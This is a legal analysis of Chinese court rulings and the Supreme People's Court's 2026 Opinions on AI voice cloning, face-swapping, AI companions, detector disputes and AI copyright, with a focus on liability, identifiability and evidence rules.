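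The court found that the company had used the claimant's name and likeness without permission. Users could also assign the claimant any relationship they liked and have what felt like a real emotional exchange with them, so the court found that the company had infringed the claimant's general personality rights as well, which a claim over the photographs alone would not have covered.

Since users had supplied the pictures and lines, the company might have expected to be treated as a neutral host. A host that merely stores uploads is generally liable only if it knew or should have known of an infringement and failed to act. The platform in the casebook's thirteen-second video case escaped liability under this rule.

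The company in He did more than store uploads: it encouraged and organised them through its rules and algorithms, and used the results to deliver a core function of the app. The court therefore treated it as a content service provider, a company that takes part in making or supplying content and is responsible for it. China Justice Observer's *Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights* (2022) singled out the ruling from the nine cases in the top court's collection.

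The court did not say which feature was decisive. Recommending content probably would not be enough on its own, since most large platforms recommend what their users upload. The training system is better evidence that the company participated, because its software selected the material and determined when the companion would send it.

The app in the He case assembled its replies from material that users had submitted. The operator of a companion that writes its own replies with a language model would have an even weaker claim to be only a host. The position of a general-purpose chatbot's operator is less clear, because if one user asks the chatbot to imitate a celebrity, the operator has not organised the creation of that character or recommended it to anyone. Since 15 July 2026, companion services have also had to follow dedicated national rules on human-like interaction. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*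 (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules as aimed at the risks of sustained emotional engagement.

### Consent, control and the ability to check

All five claimants had made their voice or image available to others. Yin had recorded audio for a client, Liao had posted videos, and Cheng had used her photo as a profile picture. The education expert had lectured in public, and the claimant in He was already a public figure. The court did not treat any of this as consent to a new AI use. A company that relies on an old recording contract or a public video therefore needs to check whether the person agreed to cloning, face-swapping or the creation of a character.

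When several companies are involved, who pays depends largely on who controlled the product and who could check it. The operators in Liao and He had designed the services that used the claimants' identities, and the bookseller could review its promoter's videos. The app operator in Yin controlled its app but had no apparent reason to doubt the voice it had bought.

The court was stricter with a distributor in a ruling that Cao (2026) reported in March 2026 in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*. A production company had face-swapped an actress's likeness into two segments of a 44-episode drama. The streaming platform had lawfully acquired the distribution rights, but the court still held it liable because it had not reviewed the content. This duty to review is a heavy burden if it means checking every episode for a familiar face, but a platform can hardly ignore viewers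 who are already discussing the actress's supposed role.

### Proving that a voice belongs to someone unknown

Those public comments also helped the actress prove that she was identifiable. The production company said the resemblance was a coincidence, but it could not reproduce its AI process to support this. Someone who is not famous will rarely have comments from strangers to rely on. Yin's advantage was that the software company had built the product from her voice alone. The court found that ordinary people could link the voice to Yin, but this is hard to take literally, since most listeners would not know who she was.

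A voice actor with weaker evidence of copying lost a case in Chengdu in December 2024 over a synthetic voice called "Meng Shuai". The claimant submitted voiceprint comparisons, which measure acoustic resemblance, showing 88.32 to 95.35 percent similarity. The company replied that it had synthesised the voice from open-source and licensed material, and showed that the same comparison tool rated a man's and a woman's voice more than 60 percent similar. The Beijing collection on technology and law appears to describe the same case, with the same figures, and names the claimant as Shi.

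The judges rejected the voiceprints as unreliable and listened to the voices themselves. They asked whether the general public could recognise Shi by ear, without a picture or technical help, and concluded that it could not, partly because Shi changed delivery to suit each script. They said that without proof of infringement, Shi had to tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity.

Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, criticises the judgment for leaving "reasonable" undefined and for not making the company disclose its training data. It also objects that the general-public standard would leave most voice actors unprotected, because only celebrities could meet it. In Yin, recognition by the relevant public was enough. The lawyer who won the case for the company partly agrees, and suggests in the Beijing collection that courts could consider listeners in the industry when the claimant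 is a voice professional.

The company has a better answer on the voiceprints, because a score of 90 percent means little without knowing how unrelated voices score on the same tool. Even so, the gap between 60 and 90 is wide, and an independent expert might have been able to explain what it meant. On the training data, the company produced a recording agreement with another person and a voice licence, but Marks & Clerk is right that this leaves open whether Shi's recordings were also used.

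*Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ruan, 2026) argues that judging identifiability from all the circumstances gives judges too much discretion, and proposes a different test for each interest. For dignity, it would be enough that the person recognises themselves. For identity, people who know the person would have to be sure that the image shows nobody else. For commercial interests, the general public would have to recognise the person at a glance.

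The proposal fits Cheng v. Sun well, since Cheng knew that the private pictures showed her and the group recognised the one Sun posted. It works less well for Yin. Ruan writes about portraits, but if the strictest test also applied to voices, Yin would probably have lost her claim for economic loss. The relevant-field test suits a voice actor better, because the people who hire voice actors are the ones likely to replace her with the clone.

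Liao suggests another argument for someone whose voice the public would not recognise. A voice actor who can prove that a company used their recordings could argue that it processed their personal information without consent, whatever the finished voice sounds like. None of the five cases tests this argument for a voice, and it would have done little to help Shi, who could not prove that the company had used any of Shi's recordings.

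## What courts, companies and the top court did afterwards

The Supreme People's Court had already endorsed two of the eight rulings when the Beijing Internet Court released them as a set in September 2025, so the release cannot have caused either endorsement. The He case, which is also a reference case in Beijing, was among the top court's typical cases by 2022, and the Yin case joined them in late May 2025.

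Typical cases do not bind other judges, even when the top court selects them, but two accounts of the selection of Yin make it sound more binding than it is. A blog post by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner compares the selection to an American court marking a decision as precedential, because it signals to lower courts how to decide similar cases. *Top court upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (Cao, 2025) presents the case as part of an instruction to judges nationwide to apply the Civil Code precisely.

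Judgments from other courts that adopt the Beijing court's reasoning are hard to find. Eight months after Yin, the Chengdu court that decided the "Meng Shuai" voice case asked only whether the general public could recognise the speaker, but the top court had not yet endorsed Yin. How someone can prove that an AI voice is theirs was still an open question in November 2026, when 上观新闻, a Shanghai news outlet, reported that about a dozen judges and assistants at the Changning District People's Court had met to discuss it. No court outside Beijing is known to have applied He to another AI companion. However, judges can follow a typical case without citing it, so the lack of citations is only weak evidence that none have done so.

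### The 2026 Opinions and the fault rule

The 2026 Opinions are much more likely than any typical case to shape what judges do. The top court set up a drafting group in 2025 and issued the text on 7 September 2026, with immediate effect. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the Opinions are a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law but guide courts in applying the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and other existing statutes. They still have considerable practical authority because the top court addressed them to every court below it.

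Under Article 3, a claimant ordinarily has to show that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it carries, what precautions the developer or provider took, and whether the user could foresee and control the harm. According to Sarah Zhao, the top court wanted to avoid burdening a young industry with excessive liability.

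In *规则转译* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang describes the Opinions as translating existing doctrine into new settings. For example, self-driving cars can injure people directly and so fall under product liability, while generative AI mainly produces information. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), the academic Fang Jianzhong welcomes the Opinions but thinks the standard for finding fault still needs to be easier to apply. This criticism is fair, since Article 3 lists many factors without ranking them.

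The fault rule is also hard to reconcile with part of Yin, in which the Beijing court ordered the app's operator to apologise even though the operator was not at fault. Read literally, Article 3 means that a company without fault bears no tort liability, so it would not owe an apology either. A judge could still order one by treating it as a remedy for violating a personality right, which the Civil Code protects in a separate book, and applying the fault rule only to damages. Articles 3 and 4 do not settle whether this approach is open to judges, which matters to any company that buys a cloned voice in good faith.

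### Voices, faces and personal data

Article 4 most closely matches a Beijing case. It covers anyone who, without consent, uses a person's voice as training material and imitates their timbre, intonation and pronunciation style to produce a synthetic voice that identifies them. The court in Yin had used the same three features to decide whether listeners could link the cloned voice to her.

Article 4 still differs from the test in Yin, where recognition by the public in the relevant field was enough. It does not say who has to recognise the voice, so a judge who requires recognition by the general public, as in Chengdu, could claim to be applying Article 4 too. Its reference to training material may also give claimants something extra to prove. Yin could prove it because the software company had worked only from her recordings, but Shi in Chengdu could not.

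Article 4 also leaves a gap further down the supply chain. For likenesses, it covers generating a virtual image and then using or publishing it, but for voices it mentions only the training and the generation. A claim against a company that only offers a voice clone made by someone else, like the app operator in Yin, would probably still have to rest on the Civil Code.

Article 4 is consistent with the outcome of Liao's likeness claim, because the article requires an image that identifies the claimant, and the face-swap template showed another person's face. Article 6 is more favourable to developers on personal information than a broad reading of Liao would be. Under that article, training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public generally does not infringe rights if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. If the processing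 would significantly affect the person, the developer needs whatever consent the law requires.

Liao might win even under this more lenient rule. The videos carried a notice that paid software had no licence to use them, which looks like an express refusal. The company was also making a commercial template from one person's face, and it is doubtful that this counts as training a model. But a developer that trains on millions of public videos can now respond much better to the argument that collecting a face is enough for liability.

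Cheng v. Sun goes further than Article 4 in one respect. Under Article 4, manipulating someone's digital image damages their reputation if it lowers other people's opinion of them, but the article has no specific rule for degrading pictures sent only to the victim. The Beijing court's reliance on human dignity can cover such pictures. Article 8 gives victims a faster remedy, an injunction against the user or the service provider. Si Yanli, a deputy head of the top court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in fabricated sexual material, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The applicant needs evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair.

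Under a rule for consumers, if a business uses AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement and the conduct amounts to fraud, courts can award punitive damages to consumers who claim them. The book-promotion case concerned the public figure's own claim, so a seller could now face claims from both the public figure and consumers.

### Does He survive the notice rule?

Article 7 takes a cautious approach to companies that provide generative AI. If a model automatically generates content that violates someone's personality rights, that person can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The provider must then act promptly, for instance by stopping the model from generating the content, or it becomes liable. If a user maliciously induced the output with infringing prompts, the user is liable, and the provider can be liable too if it ignores a notice.

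In He, by contrast, the court held the company responsible as a content service provider, because it had organised users' uploads into a core function of its app. A companion operator might now argue that it has no duty to act until the public figure complains. The drafters' reasoning gives this argument some support, because they considered generative AI similar enough to older online services to apply the Civil Code's safe harbour by analogy, as the top court's newspaper reported in *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026).

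This does not overrule He, however, because the safe harbour has an exception. Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a provider that knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, even without a notice. The Opinions contain no separate article on this "red flag" rule, but the top court's adjudication committee said that judges could still apply it. A company that sorts companions by relationship and recommends one modelled on a public figure can hardly claim that it did not know. The claimant could also rely on Article 4, since the company itself used the name and likeness.

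Article 7 helps with a situation that the He case left unclear. If a user gets a general-purpose chatbot to imitate a celebrity, the celebrity's claim is first against the user, and the provider ordinarily has to act once it receives a notice. The He case is still most useful against services whose design encourages users to recreate real people.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In a copyright suit against an AI developer or provider, the claimant must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the claimant's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, who heads the top court's intellectual property division, explained at the press conference that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the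 Chinese Academy of Sciences, called this duty the most significant breakthrough in the copyright rules, according to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026).

The court in Tang had reasoned in much the same way when it required the platform to explain a result that only the platform could check. But Tang sued for breach of contract over how a detector had classified one post, while the new duty applies to developers defending copyright claims. That duty would not directly help a voice actor like Shi, who needed to know what was in a company's training data but was not suing over copyright.

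The official accounts of the Opinions do not mention AI-text detectors. Article 2 comes closest to covering a user like Tang, with its general principle that courts should protect people's right to know and to choose when a system makes automated decisions about them. Tang's case therefore remains the more specific guide for platforms that penalise users based on a detector's result.

### The copyright questions left open

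Li Jian said that views had differed widely during drafting on whether AI-generated content can have copyright and on how to treat training with unlicensed works. The Opinions therefore set no rules on either question. On the same day, officials from the top court's research office and others published a commentary, which Yicai quotes. It lists three requirements for a work: human creation, originality and a definite form of expression. It also cites the lack of any foreign precedent for legislation on the matter as a reason to wait. That claim is too strong, since Britain legislated for copyright in computer-generated works in 1988.

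The omission leaves the standing of Li v. Liu largely unchanged. Unlike Yin and He, it still lacks the top court's endorsement, and the Opinions give judges no new reason to follow it. The judgment is most open to challenge on the first of the three requirements, because critics doubt that choosing prompts and settings amounts to creating the picture.

Other courts have become more demanding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, report that the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai held in November 2025 that unstructured, list-like prompts are mere ideas. The plaintiff's prompts in Li v. Liu might not have passed that test. The June 2026 newsletter of 植德律师事务所 records a ruling by the Guangzhou Internet Court that an AI illustration was not a work because the claimant had not sufficiently proved how it was created. The Guangzhou ruling is compatible with Li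 v. Liu because it rested on a lack of evidence, but the Huangpu court seems to disagree with that decision about what prompts can contribute.

The commentary describes two views on training AI models with copyrighted works. One is that training is fair use or does not infringe, because it resembles human learning, usually does not reproduce the works, and would be impossibly expensive if developers had to find every copyright owner. The other is that models can reproduce works or generate works that compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair-use provisions do not cover training. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling that accepted fair use and refused to order the deletion of training data. None of the eight Beijing cases offers a competing answer.

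The top court plans to fill these gaps at first with reference cases and answers on its internal question-and-answer service for judges, and to make rules once it has more experience. It could still give Li v. Liu national standing by adopting it as a reference case, but it could just as easily choose a stricter one. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for rules on who owns AI-generated output, so the answer may eventually come from outside the courts.

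### Did the Beijing cases influence the Opinions?

Official accounts of the drafting do not credit the Beijing Internet Court. The top court's newspaper reports that the drafters reviewed frequent questions from judges, rulings in the national case database and foreign law, and consulted local courts, industry, academics and government departments. It mentions two well-known disputes over AI hallucinations, one that the provider won and one that the provider lost, but neither is among the eight cases.

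Two days after the Opinions appeared, a profile of the Beijing court in 人民法院报 listed its rulings on generated images, cloned voices, face-swapping and degrading pictures. It said the court had helped to draft and assess several legal documents on data, personal information and AI, but did not name those documents or mention the Opinions. Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* presents the 2024 voice ruling as an earlier example alongside the new rules, but does not call it their source.

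Yin probably influenced Article 4. The Civil Code extends the rules on likeness to the voice but does not include the three-part description (timbre, intonation and pronunciation), and the top court had studied and endorsed Yin more than a year before it issued the Opinions. The evidence is circumstantial, since those three features are also a natural way to describe a voice.

The case for influence is weaker elsewhere. Article 7 follows the Civil Code's notice rule and starts from a more lenient position than He. The evidence rule resembles Tang, but the opacity of AI systems gave the drafters sufficient reason to adopt it independently. Administrative rules had also addressed many of the same issues. Fang points to regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which among other things require providers to respect intellectual property and personal information.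 It is also harder to attribute influence to the September 2025 release than to the rulings it collected, because the top court already knew the most influential of them.

### What companies changed

There is very little public evidence that companies have changed their practices. The withdrawal of the voice products in Yin and the order to restore Tang's post affected only the parties. No company is known to have publicly attributed new platform terms, voice licences or appeal procedures to the eight cases. The only company comment in the 人民法院报 profile is from a platform's in-house lawyer, who praises the court for settling similar disputes in batches and does not discuss AI.

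Labelling is the most visible change, but national regulation explains it better than the court's cases do. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* dates the mandatory labelling measures to 1 September 2025, nine days before the court released the cases, so a platform that introduced AI labels that autumn already had a legal duty to do so. Changes to companion apps are also hard to attribute to the court, because these apps have had their own national rules since July 2026.

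Lawyers have published far more advice than evidence of how companies responded. Sarah Zhao expects records of where training data came from to matter in litigation as well as compliance, and Ran and colleagues wrote their survey of Chinese rulings with service providers in mind. This advice shows what lawyers think the rulings require, and some clients have presumably followed it. Dated copies of platform terms and voice contracts from before and after April 2024 would be better evidence, especially if they showed a new clause on cloning. For Tang, it would help to know how many users appeal against AI-text findings and how often they succeed.
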